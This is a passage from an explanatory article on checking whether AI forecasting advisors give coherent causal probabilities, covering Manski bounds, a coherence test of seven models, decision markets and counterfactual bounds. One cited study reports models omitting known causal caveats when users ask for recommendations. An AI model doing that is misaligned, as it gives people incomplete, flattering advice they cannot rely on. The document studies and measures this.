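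P(y | do(x)) = P(x) × P(y | x) + P(not x) × q

The identity assumes only that x works the same way whether someone imposes it or not. Records can supply every term on the right except q, and since q is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to those two values gives the lowest and highest possible answers:

P(x) × P(y | x) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x) × P(y | x) + P(not x)

For the batteries, P(slow) = 0.682 and P(kept | slow) = 0.598, so the lower bound is 0.408 and the upper bound is 0.408 + 0.318 = 0.726. The back-door answer of 0.526 lies between them and implies that q is about 0.371. This is lower than P(kept | slow) because 113 of the 159 fast-charged batteries came from the older line.

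Such limits are called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. *CIVeX* (2026), a paper on checking the actions of AI agents, lists them among the alternatives to back-door and other adjustment formulas. The council has a 0.5 chance of adopting the charge and a 0.6 chance of meeting the target if it does, so the bounds are 0.30 and 0.80. An advisor that answers 0.25 or 0.85 for an imposed charge has contradicted itself, regardless of its assumptions about grants, buses or voters.

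The distance between the bounds is always P(not x), the probability that the policy would not be adopted without intervention. If the advisor is 95% sure that the council will adopt the charge, its conditional and interventional answers can differ by at most 5 percentage points. The bounds are weakest for policies that a council is unlikely to choose on its own, and they exclude almost nothing if the advisor thinks adoption has only a 5% chance.

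The bounds also cannot detect when an advisor confuses observing a policy with imposing it. Such an advisor gives the observed rate P(y | x) as its interventional answer, and that rate always lies inside the bounds, because it is the answer that results when q equals P(y | x).

The tester can close this gap by also asking the advisor for q: "Suppose the council rejects the charge. How likely is it that the city would have met its target with the charge?" In the grant example, the grant is unlikely if the council says no, so the answer should be 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.30. By the identity, the probability of meeting the target under an imposed charge must then be 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.45. The tester needs only four answers and no list of confounders. The question concerns only the potential outcome under the charge; claims about both potential outcomes at once are subject to further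 limits.

### Potash's test of seven models

LawZero, an AI safety organisation, has proposed training an AI system to predict rather than act, with a penalty for inconsistent probabilities. Potash tested whether current models give consistent probabilities without such training. The study mostly checks whether their probabilities satisfy the law of total probability, P(X) = Σ_z P(z) × P(X | z), when the model has to infer z from records. Its causal items use the back-door formula instead.

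In one item, three sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and a table shows how often each source has been right before. The model has to infer whether one of them, a newspaper, is careful or careless. The correct probabilities are 0.258 for careful and 0.742 for careless. The correct probability of closure is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked the model for each of these probabilities in a separate call and compared its direct answer for the overall probability with the one its other answers implied.

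The difference between the two, which Potash calls the residual, is measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale a move from 1% to 2% is about as large as one from 33% to 50%, so small percentage-point errors about rare events still matter, as they do in the arbitrage metric. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

A model may have a large residual because its answers change with the wording, or because its beliefs conflict regardless of wording. To separate these causes, Potash asked some items in three wordings ("What is the probability that...", "How likely is it that..." and "Estimate the probability that..."). The variance of the residual across the wordings gives the rewording noise, σ². Averaging an item's residual over three wordings still leaves noise with a variance of σ²/3, so Potash subtracted σ²/3 from the mean square of these averages. The square root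 of what remains is the persistent residual.

| Model | Average size of residual | Rewording noise | Persistent residual | Correlation of residual with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
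| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

These figures cover the items without causal questions. The two most coherent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. GLM and Gemini have the same average residual for different reasons. GLM's residuals mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's stay away from zero, so asking again doesn't remove them. The persistent residual was clearly above zero for Gemini, Haiku, DeepSeek and, at a much smaller size, GPT. For these models, its direction mostly varied from item to item, so no fixed correction would remove it.

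Real policy questions show a similar pattern. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on the findings of 40 published policy evaluations. On surprising findings with three possible answers (an increase, a decrease or no significant change), accuracy was 69%. Taking the majority of ten answers raised this only to 71.9%, because the models tended to repeat the same mistake.

More reasoning did not make the models in Potash's study more coherent. GPT and Opus used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, and DeepSeek used about 16,900. When two wordings of the same question led a model to reason for different lengths, its answers were no more coherent with the longer reasoning. The kind of item mattered more. No model's average residual exceeded 0.055 on simple items that stated every number, but Gemini's reached 0.64 and Haiku's 0.80 on claims with several linked parts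 and evidence given in words such as "usually". Policy advice usually looks more like these multi-part claims.

Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors. Answers with a residual above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with a residual of at most 0.1. Part of this is arithmetic, since if the direct and implied answers are far apart, at least one must be far from the truth. Which of the two was further off varied by model. When the residual was above 0.5, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku.

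The models almost always passed on the causal items, and five of the seven had average residuals of at most 0.002. DeepSeek and GLM each made one mistake, both on the same table of 300 batteries. DeepSeek put the chance of keeping capacity under imposed slow charging at 0.6735, and GLM put it at 0.375 under imposed fast charging. The correct answers were 0.605 and 0.275. Both models had given the observed rates instead, 132/196 and 39/104. In separate calls, both had given the right share for each production line and the right success rate within each line. Those numbers imply the correct answers, so a tester could have found both mistakes without an answer key.

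But this part of the study is small and easy. Each model faced only ten causal instances, two from each of five tables. Every table included all the counts, and the only confounder was named in the text. Each model was also told to suppose slow charging "regardless of whether it came from the older production line". A city council has no such table and can't be sure that the grant is the only confounder. The link between residuals and errors comes from the study's other items, so it is untested for causal answers.

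### When nobody supplies the table

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, studied prompts that don't make clear whether someone observed a value or set it. They told GPT-4o mini to act as a grocery shopper, gave it the current price of a product, and asked what the shopper had paid last time. They varied the current price from zero to twice the normal price, and the model's answers for both the past price and the price of a competing product rose with it. These prices do move together in real shops, but changing today's price in an experiment can't change what the shopper had already paid.

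The confusion also distorted the model's predictions of what people would buy. In a survey of about 1,000 people, demand fell steadily as the price rose, whereas the model's simulated demand first rose and then fell. Telling the model that the experimenter had drawn the price at random reduced the error for every GPT model tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. These models are now old, but if one prompt can stand for two questions with different correct answers, no model can answer both correctly with the same number.

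Newer models often recognise confounding when a story contains it. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) includes 1,360 cases in which an association suggests a causal claim that the evidence doesn't support. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the claim in 17.3% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 3.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 1.5%. A model that rejected every causal claim would score perfectly on these cases, so models must also be tested on valid claims. On a balanced set of 100 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected all the invalid claims but accepted only 60% of the valid ones. An advisor that rejects valid claims in this way would tell the council that adoption and imposition differ even after a lottery.

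A model may also recognise a confounder but fail to account for it. In a further 1,000 cases, five older models named the flaw 77% to 91% of the time, but in about half of all cases they named it and still endorsed the claim.

The purpose of a question can affect a model's causal caution more than the question's content does. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models six reports in which companies that used AI did better in some way, without evidence that AI was the reason. When Okumura asked for an academic examination of cause and effect, 92% to 100% of each model's responses named a specific problem, such as a confounder or reverse causation. When Okumura asked for management advice based on the same data, only 7% to 18% did. Most of those came from the one scenario with the question "How should we judge this?" In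 the other five, where Okumura asked for help proposing or explaining a course of action, 1 response in 200 named such a problem.

A single follow-up asking the model to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" brought the figure back to between 73% and 100%. The models could therefore identify the problem but usually didn't mention it to someone who wanted a recommendation. Okumura scored only the text of the responses, and a response can omit a caveat without giving a wrong probability. Even so, a council that asks how to present a congestion charge to the public is making the kind of request that led the models to omit the caveats.

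High scores on causal reasoning tests are weak evidence against such failures. Each question in CLadder, a widely used test from 2023, describes a causal diagram, gives some probabilities and has a yes-or-no answer. Recent reasoning models regularly score above 90%. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that many CLadder questions about average effects can be answered by just comparing the first two probabilities. That shortcut would also give the right answer for the batteries, since slow charging looks better in the raw figures and really is better. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the background conditions and the causal diagram, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. A simple statistical classifier that used only surface features of the text reached 87%.

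A check that requires a numerical answer is harder to pass by comparing two observed rates. For the batteries, that comparison gives the right direction, but it isn't enough to get from 0.598 to 0.526.

Models do much worse when they have to work out what to compare. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested AI agents on simulated systems with hidden causes. When the question named the comparison, the best agents answered almost everything correctly. In a second set of tasks, the agents had to find out why a production system was failing, using misleading data and up to 15 experiments. GPT-6 Astra gave an acceptable repair and explanation in 43% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had answered 96% of the simple causal questions correctly, did so in under 4%. Not all of these failures came from confusing observation with intervention, since many agents found the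 right control but set it to the wrong level. But when the observed correlation pointed in the opposite direction to the true effect, the three leading models recommended a working repair in only 38% to 56% of cases.

### A check for real policy advice

None of these studies asked a model for both probabilities about a real policy and compared them. A tester could do this by combining the back-door formula with the three-part identity.

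The first step is to define the charge, the monitors, the year and what "imposed" means. A national lottery among cities is a good way to impose the charge because it makes clear that the selection reveals nothing about the city, and Gui and Toubia's results suggest that saying so helps. The imposed charge must have the same price, hours and start date as the one the council would adopt, and it must come without extra money for buses, which would be a second policy. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) explains why this definition has to come first. Someone who accepts an action as the intended intervention only when the results match the prediction can never be wrong. Without the definition, an advisor could similarly explain away any awkward answer by saying that it meant a different kind of imposition.

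Next, the tester asks the advisor, in a session of its own, what could influence both the council's decision and the air. For each factor it names, the tester asks whether the charge could change it, and removes those it could, such as traffic volume. Suppose only the grant remains. The tester then puts the following questions in separate sessions and gets these (invented) answers:

| Question | Answer |
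|---|---|
| Will the council adopt the charge? | 0.50 |
| If the council adopts it, will the city meet the target? | 0.60 |
| If the lottery imposes it, will the city meet the target? | 0.60 |
| If the council rejects it, would the city have met the target with the charge? | 0.30 |
| Will the city get the grant? | 0.50 |
| If the council adopts the charge, will the city get the grant? | 0.80 |
| If the lottery imposes the charge, will the city get the grant? | 0.50 |
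| With the charge and the grant, will the city meet the target? | 0.70 |
| With the charge but no grant, will the city meet the target? | 0.20 |

The answer for an imposed charge, 0.60, lies within the bounds of 0.30 and 0.80, so it passes the simplest test. But the three-part identity and the back-door formula both require 0.45, which leaves a residual of 0.61 in log-odds. The answer for an adopted charge is consistent with the other answers, since 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60. The advisor most likely answered the question about imposing a charge as if it were about observing one, as DeepSeek and GLM did with the batteries.

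Asking about the grant both under adoption and under the lottery provides a separate test, which applies Gui and Toubia's question about past prices to policy. The government awards the grant without regard to the charge, so the lottery can't change the chance of a grant, and the advisor's answer for the lottery must equal its answer without any condition. The tester could also ask about last year's pollution or the age of the city's buses. If the advisor's answers to these questions change when the lottery imposes the charge, it is treating the draw as information about the city.

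The test also needs a case in which the conditional and interventional answers must be the same. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026), an audit of models that forecast time series, simulates data in which a common cause influences both the policy variable and the outcome, then removes its influence on the policy variable and simulates the data again. The equivalent here is a city whose council has agreed to adopt the charge if, and only if, the lottery picks it. An advisor that always lowers its estimate for an imposed policy would fail this case, and one that always repeats its estimate would fail the case with the grant.

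Each question should come in several wordings, so that the tester can distinguish persistent contradictions from noise caused by rewording. Half of the sessions should ask for a recommendation to the council and half for an analysis, because Okumura's results suggest that the two may differ. The number of answers required limits how many confounders the tester can include. Five yes-or-no confounders have 32 combinations, and the back-door formula requires the probability of each combination and the chance of success within it. The three-part identity always requires four answers, so it is the better choice when there are many confounders.

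If the imposed charge works like the adopted one, a violation of the identity means at least one of the four answers is wrong. A mismatch with the back-door formula is weaker evidence, because the advisor may have used a confounder that it didn't list. The tester can let the advisor add to its list once and then repeat the questions. The wording of this request matters. In Chang and Geng's experiments, GPT-5.2 corrected about a quarter of its causal mistakes after feedback on the answer alone, and 78% after a critique of its causal reasoning.

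An advisor that fails to account for the grant can give 0.60 to both main questions and pass every test in this design. Without a table, it also has to supply the rates itself, and it may combine false rates correctly. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests knowledge of such rates separately, by comparing models' answers with large population surveys. To learn whether the residual predicts errors about policies as well, a tester would need policies whose effects researchers have already estimated. The tester could start with *InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 744 published social science studies across many areas of policy, although a model may have memorized the published results.

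## Why bets on untried policies do not reveal their effects

De Finetti's theorem lets a tester turn any incoherent set of ordinary forecasts into a sure profit. A tester might try the same method on an advisor that confuses what to expect if a council adopts a charge with the effect of imposing one. The obvious candidate is the called-off bet, which is cancelled if the council doesn't choose the policy.

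Under the beliefs in the grant example, the city has a 0.60 chance of meeting its air-quality target if the council adopts the charge and a 0.45 chance if a lottery imposes it. A called-off bet on the target refunds the buyer if the council rejects the charge, so buying it at price p has an expected gain of 0.5 × (0.60 − p). The fair price is 0.60 and does not depend on the 0.45 figure. An advisor that sold the bet at 0.45 would lose 0.075 on average. The bet therefore gives the advisor a reason to state the right conditional probability, but no reason to work out the interventional one.

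A separate bet on the imposed charge doesn't help either. If nobody holds the lottery, the bookmaker refunds every such bet, and the advisor can quote 0.45, 0.60 or 0.99 without losing anything.

### Markets that advise on decisions

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that called-off bets could guide decisions. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay 1 if an event happens, and the price is used as an estimate of the event's probability. Hanson's decision market has one such market for each option and refunds the bets on options that are not chosen. Under futarchy, his proposal for government, voters choose the measure of success and market prices determine which policies are adopted. A council could run one market on whether the target will be met with the charge and another on whether it will be met without the charge, then choose the option with the higher price.

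Dynomight's blog post *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) objects that such prices have all the problems of observational studies. At the time, a play-money market put the chance of a nuclear launch in combat at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Related prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. A no-fly zone could raise the risk by bringing NATO and Russian planes into combat. But a declaration would also reveal that NATO's leaders were aggressive, and aggressive leaders might raise the risk in other ways, such as by sending tanks. The two prices are consistent with either explanation.

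In 2025 Dynomight restated the argument with an example about Tesla. Suppose traders think Elon Musk is a slightly poor chief executive, so that firing him would raise the share price a little. They have also heard a rumour that the chair of the board hates him and wants to ruin the company out of spite. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, so traders expect the share price to be lower if he is fired. A board that treated this forecast as the effect of firing him would keep a chief executive whom traders think it should replace.

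The problem arises even when everyone has the same information. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), by the LessWrong user Anders_H, describes seven equally likely states of the world, and everyone knows what happens in each. In two of them, North Korea launches a nuclear attack on the US, whoever is president. One candidate wins in three states and the other in four, and each wins in one of the two states with an attack. Market prices would imply a risk of 1/3 under the first candidate and 1/4 under the second, when the risk is 2/7 under either.

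Even a careful reading of prices needs a causal assumption. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond* (2026) estimated that a candidate named Platner was lowering the Democrats' chance of winning by about 10 percentage points. It inferred this from how the price of a Democratic win moved with the price of Platner dropping out. The post acknowledges that this works only if the news mainly changed his chance of dropping out and didn't independently change the party's prospects. It recommends trading the two conditional contracts directly, which would remove the need to infer their prices. But a scandal that forced Platner out might still hurt any replacement.

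### Bets that survive only on good news

If a council promises to follow the prices in order to remove hidden motives, the promise creates another problem, which Dynomight showed with a bent coin. Suppose a buyer thinks the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 20% or 60%, which makes 40% overall. A contract that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.40. Now suppose a scanner will measure the coin first, and the bet will stand only if heads is more likely than tails. The buyer gets a refund if the chance is 20%, so the bet goes ahead only if it is 60%. The contract's fair price is now 0.60, although the buyer still thinks the coin has a 40% chance of heads.

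A market acts like a weaker scanner. If the bet stands only when the final price is above 0.50, a bet that stands suggests that other traders have learned something good about the coin, so the buyer should offer somewhat more than 0.40. Sceptics have less reason to trade, as Dynomight pointed out in 2022. Someone who thinks a price of 0.30 is too high may be right, but if the price then falls below a cut-off of 0.25, the organiser cancels the bet and the sceptic earns nothing.

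The distortion can also reverse the order of two options. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is heads. Traders bet on both, and the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds bets on the other. Suppose everyone will learn which way B lands a day before the market closes. Someone who buys B at 0.90 gains 0.10 if B lands heads. If it lands tails, its price collapses and the buyer gets a refund. Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran this market, and the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* (2025), reports that B's price soon rose to 90%.

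The prices in that market were right by the time it closed, because everyone then knew what B was. Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which nobody knows the closing time. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals B's nature, so the two events are equally likely to come first. A bet on B stands if the market closes first (0.5) or if the organiser first reveals a heads coin (0.5 × 0.59), which makes 0.795. It wins with probability 0.59. The fair price is therefore 0.59/0.795, or about 0.74, and it stays there until one of the two events happens. If the market closes first, the organiser flips B even though A is more likely to land heads. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the organiser would also choose B over a coin with a 70% chance of heads, which would lower it by eleven.

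### Why no payout rule helps

Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts can't solve the problem as long as the bets remain called-off bets. Suppose a trader pays x for a contract on the charge, the market closes at price y, and z is 1 if the city would meet its target with the charge and 0 otherwise. The payout can be any function f(x, y, z), except that if y is below a cut-off c, the council rejects the charge and the trader gets x back.

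The proof compares two beliefs about the charge. Here it is with invented numbers:

| | First trader | Second trader |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the price ends below the cut-off | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of meeting the target with the charge, if the price ends at or above the cut-off | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of meeting the target with the charge, if the price ends below it | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Overall chance of meeting the target with the charge | 0.7 | 0.5 |

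The traders also agree on how the final price and the outcome vary together whenever the bet stands. Each expects the contract to pay

E[f] = P(y < c) × x + P(y ≥ c) × E[f(x, y, z) | y ≥ c]

Every term on the right is the same for both traders, so they value the contract equally under every possible f. Because they disagree by 20 percentage points about the city's chances with the charge, no payout rule can make both of them bid what they believe.

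The two traders differ in their belief about q, the term in the three-part identity for the chance that a city without the charge would have met its target if it had adopted the charge. The proof works because a called-off bet refunds the same amount whatever the rejected charge would have done, so traders earn nothing for getting q right.

### What the replies leave standing

Hanson first answered that traders and decision makers should use the same conditional, but declined to say which one. This answer does not refute Dynomight's claim, because it doesn't assert that prices converge to interventional probabilities. It would suit a council that valued a policy for the good news its adoption would bring, but this council wants a policy that makes the air cleaner.

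In his second answer, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson agrees that both coin markets produce badly biased prices. He attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set prices but before someone decides. He proposes letting people with inside knowledge trade and announcing shortly beforehand when a decision will be made. If the timing is uncertain, the organiser can open a market just before each possible decision and include "wait" as a third option.

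The remedies would work in the grant example, where the two probabilities differ only because adoption is evidence of the grant. Once officials who know about the grant have traded, adoption gives traders no new information. The price of the bet on the charge is then 0.7 if the grant is coming and 0.2 if it isn't, and in each case the conditional and interventional probabilities are equal. But this works only if the price reflects everything that influences both the decision and the air, including anything the councillors know and haven't told anyone.

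How often this fails in practice is uncertain. Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*, also by Hanson, constructs a case in which a company should dismiss its chief executive but the prices favour keeping the person. He then varies the assumed relationship between the two share prices and finds that such reversals are rare. This finding rests on assumed distributions rather than real decisions, and Hanson wants laboratory experiments because theory has limits. Critics also argue that traders can create a confounder themselves. If traders expect the market to approve expensive projects only when the economy is strong, approval becomes a sign of a strong economy. That raises the price of the bet on approval and makes approval more likely. The effect should be largest when each trader knows little about the economy, which is also when a market that pools their knowledge would be most useful.

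Other defenders accept that many prices are wrong but expect the best option to have the highest price. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a forthcoming study will show that the council should close the centre to all cars. Betting on that option carries little risk, because the bookmaker will almost certainly refund the bet, so its price can rise far above what anyone thinks the policy would achieve. The incentive to overbid disappears as the option approaches first place, because a trader whose own bid would put it there can't treat its success as a sign that somebody else has good information. That trader should bid only what the policy seems to be worth.

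This reply is convincing when traders know that the decision is about to be made. It fails in the coin market with a random closing time, where the worse coin is still ahead when the organiser chooses. Even when the reply succeeds, it supports only the market's ranking of the options. A council that must weigh cleaner air against the cost to drivers also needs to know how much the charge would help.

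*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* compares the coin market to gerrymandering, which is a real defect but takes some contrivance to produce. In the coin market, for example, the traders knew the exact odds, and the organiser promised to reveal the decisive fact before the choice. The newsletter also describes a rock-paper-scissors match in which the traders' moves followed market prices. The traders won 4–3, but random moves would also win half the time.

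### Settling bets by lottery

Randomisation can make a bet depend on a policy's effect. In Dynomight's simplest version, the decision maker rolls a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, everyone gets a refund and the decision maker is free to choose, and may follow the prices. On 20, a coin flip decides the policy and the bets stand. The coin flip carries no information about the council's grant, so the fair price of a bet on the charge falls from 0.60 to 0.45.

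*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) works out how to do this without refunding most of the bets. It starts with a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%. The expert can earn money only by correcting A's price, and only if the manager hires A. The expert can therefore profit by pushing B's price below 70% so that the manager hires A, even though the expert believes B is better.

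Their solution is to give every option some chance of selection and to divide the expert's score by that chance. If the manager picks option a with probability dₐ, and an honest scoring rule would award sₐ for the forecast about it, the expected payment is

Σₐ dₐ × (sₐ/dₐ) = Σₐ sₐ

The probabilities cancel, so the expert gains nothing by influencing the choice. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule rewards honesty in a market that always selects the best-looking option. Chen and colleagues extended the result to every decision rule that gives some option no chance of being chosen. Both results concern experts who care only about their expected score and consider one forecast at a time.

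The two traders in the earlier table show how this escapes Dynomight's theorem. Suppose that when the price ends below the cut-off, the council still adopts the charge one time in ten and multiplies all the bets by ten. For the second trader, the fair price p now satisfies

0.5 × (0.8 − p) + 0.5 × 0.1 × 10 × (0.2 − p) = 0

which gives p = 0.5. The same calculation for the first trader gives 0.7. With ordinary refunds, both would have paid 0.8. The bets now reveal what each trader believes about the charge, because a low price no longer guarantees a refund.

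To get this information, the council must sometimes adopt a charge that the market has just rated poorly. Reducing the chance to one in a thousand makes such mistakes rarer, but the bets must then be a thousand times larger. Chen and colleagues show that the organiser's worst possible loss grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that transfers this risk to a third party. Chen and colleagues also doubt that anyone would believe a manager who promised to hire the worse developer now and then. Their model also leaves out traders with an outside stake, such as a company hoping to build the toll gates.

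In Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests a less demanding option, which is to randomly reject about 5% of the proposals that the market has approved. This gives good estimates of what happens without a policy, but estimates of what happens with it may still be biased. A national government could instead take bets on charges in 100 cities, impose them in five chosen at random, and use the betting prices to advise the other 95. Dynomight proposes the same arrangement for expensive scientific trials.

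A council with a single advisor could avoid the problem by asking only for a recommended action. In a later article, Chen and colleagues also consider this approach, with payments that align the expert's interests with the decision maker's. The council then doesn't need to randomise, but it doesn't get the probabilities that a consistency check would compare.

### Checking an advisor when no bet can

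Existing models already give answers that could be mistaken for estimates of a policy's effect. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026) describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a US law pausing the training of frontier AI models. The model put the chance of an AI-caused event doing more than $1 billion in damage at 62% if the law passed and 8% if it didn't. It gave the law a 1.5% chance of passing and reasoned that only a severe shock, probably one involving such damage, could get it passed. It gave the higher figure for this reason, and not because it expected a pause to cause disasters.

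No bettor can exploit these answers. They imply an overall risk of 0.015 × 0.62 + 0.985 × 0.08 = 8.8%, and a model that also gave that figure would still be coherent. But the answers barely constrain the risk under an imposed pause, because the bounds that need no causal diagram allow any value from 0.9% to 99.4%.

FutureSearch's remedy is to tell its forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision maker and to forecast each option as a separate hypothetical. The company expects this to work when one person decides, supplies the context, acts soon and can't easily reverse the decision. Like Hanson's remedies, these conditions leave little room for hidden information to affect the choice. A city council doesn't meet the first condition. FutureSearch has a track record for its ordinary forecasts, but its evidence that these instructions produce causal forecasts is that the model's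 reasoning looks right.

An advisor can contradict itself about an imposed policy even when no bet could prove it. In the grant example, an answer of 0.25 for an imposed charge is below the lower bound of 0.30, which is the advisor's own probability that the council adopts the charge and the city meets the target. A bettor would like to buy "would meet the target with the charge" at 0.25 and sell "adopts and meets" at 0.30:

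| What is true | Buy at 0.25 | Sell at 0.30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council adopts, city meets target | +0.75 | −0.70 | +0.05 |
| Council adopts, city misses target | −0.25 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| Council rejects, city would have met it with the charge | +0.75 | +0.30 | +1.05 |
| Council rejects, city would have missed it with the charge | −0.25 | +0.30 | +0.05 |

In theory the profit is certain, but if the council rejects the charge, nobody can tell which of the last two rows applies or settle the first bet. Refunding the bet in that case would make it a called-off bet, for which the advisor would quote 0.60 instead of 0.25. The contradiction is still real, provided that an imposed charge works the same way as an adopted one and that there is a fact about what a rejected charge would have done.

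The bounds allow an advisor to answer 0.60 for both an adopted and an imposed charge. To check whether these answers are inconsistent, the tester should get the advisor to commit to either an answer about a rejected charge or a list of confounders before comparing its numbers. Without that commitment, the two answers may be consistent.

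## What a policy would have caused: the limits probability sets

Once an advisor has committed to an answer about a charge that the council rejected, the tester still needs to know which answers are possible. The laws of probability set limits, which the tester can find by grouping cities according to how they would respond to a charge.

### Four types of city

A city either would or would not meet its air-quality target with the charge, and either would or would not meet it without. That makes four response types:

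| Type | With the charge | Without the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Always meets | Meets | Meets |
| Helped | Meets | Misses |
| Hurt | Misses | Meets |
| Never meets | Misses | Misses |

Four types may seem too few, since hundreds of things affect a city's air. But Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, point out that hidden causes can always be grouped by the response they produce, and there are only four possible responses. (This assumes that there is a fact about what would happen under each policy, which some philosophers dispute.)

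Their example shows why the mix of types matters. Bob goes to 90% of the parties that Ann attends and stays away from 90% of those she misses. Tonight neither of them is there. How likely is it that Bob would have come if Ann had? The attendance record fits two explanations that give different answers. If Bob misses some of her parties because he is ill or busy, the probability is 90%. If he misses them only when he is angry with her, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, the probability is 100%, because an angry Bob would have come tonight, so his absence shows that he isn't angry.

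A city's council also either adopts the charge or rejects it, which splits the four types into eight possible states. One causal rule connects these states to the record. The observed outcome in each city is the potential outcome under the choice its council made. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the consistency condition, which is not the same as a consistency check. The condition fails if an imposed charge works differently from an adopted one.

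With this rule, every probability the tester might ask about is a sum over some of the eight states:

P(adopts and meets) = P(always meets, adopts) + P(helped, adopts)

P(rejects and meets) = P(always meets, rejects) + P(hurt, rejects)

P(meets | do(charge)) = P(always meets) + P(helped)

P(meets | do(no charge)) = P(always meets) + P(hurt)

The linear program for ordinary forecasts then works as before, with the eight states in place of the observable outcomes. The tester can use it to find the largest sure profit from a set of answers, or to hold some answers fixed and find the lowest and highest values that another could take. In the grant example, the second method gives the same limits for an imposed charge, 0.30 and 0.80, as the three-part identity did.

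### A lottery among cities

Suppose a national government takes a large number of cities and imposes the charge on some of them, chosen at random. Of the cities with the charge, 70% meet the target, compared with 40% of the others. Because the choice is random, both groups have the same mix of city types, apart from chance differences.

Let s be the share of cities that the charge hurts. The cities that meet the target without the charge are the "always meets" and "hurt" types, so the share that always meets is 0.4 − s. The cities that meet it with the charge are the "always meets" and "helped" types, so the share that the charge helps is 0.7 − (0.4 − s) = 0.3 + s. That leaves 0.3 − s that never meet the target. No share can be negative, so s lies between 0 and 0.3, and the share of cities for which the charge makes the difference lies between 0.3 and 0.6. All of the following mixes would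 produce the same lottery results:

| Hurt | Helped | Always meets | Never meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |

An advisor that accepts the lottery results but says the charge makes the difference in only 20% of cities has contradicted itself, since s would have to be −0.1. A bettor could exploit the three answers as follows:

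| Type of city | Buy "makes the difference" at 0.2 | Sell "meets with the charge" at 0.7 | Buy "meets without it" at 0.4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always meets | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.1 |
| Helped | +0.8 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Hurt | −0.2 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +1.1 |
| Never meets | −0.2 | +0.7 | −0.4 | +0.1 |

The bettor stakes three units for a sure profit of 0.1, or about 0.033 per unit. The profit is notional, because nobody sees both potential outcomes for the same city. The per-unit figure assumes that all three answers are equally open to correction. If the lottery has established the 0.7 and the 0.4, the third answer is too low by at least the full 0.1.

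Advisors that say 0.35 and 0.55 both pass, but the first answer implies that the charge hurts one city in 20 and the second that it hurts one in four. The difference doesn't matter to a council that knows nothing about its own type, because its chance of meeting the target is 0.7 with the charge and 0.4 without it under either answer. But a government that plans to impose the charge everywhere has much more reason to look for the cities the charge would hurt if they are one in four rather than one in 20.

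The lottery result is not direct evidence for any of these answers. The charge raises the share of cities meeting the target by 30 percentage points, but this equals the share of cities it helps only if it hurts none.

### Was the charge necessary?

When a charged city meets its target, people may ask whether the charge was the reason. Tian and Pearl define the probability of necessity as the chance that such a city would have missed the target without the charge. The charged cities that met the target are the "always meets" and "helped" types, which make up 0.7 of the total, and the charge was necessary only for those it helped. The probability of necessity therefore lies between 0.3/0.7 and 0.6/0.7, or about 0.43 and 0.86. Because this range includes 0.5, the lottery can't establish whether the charge was probably the reason.

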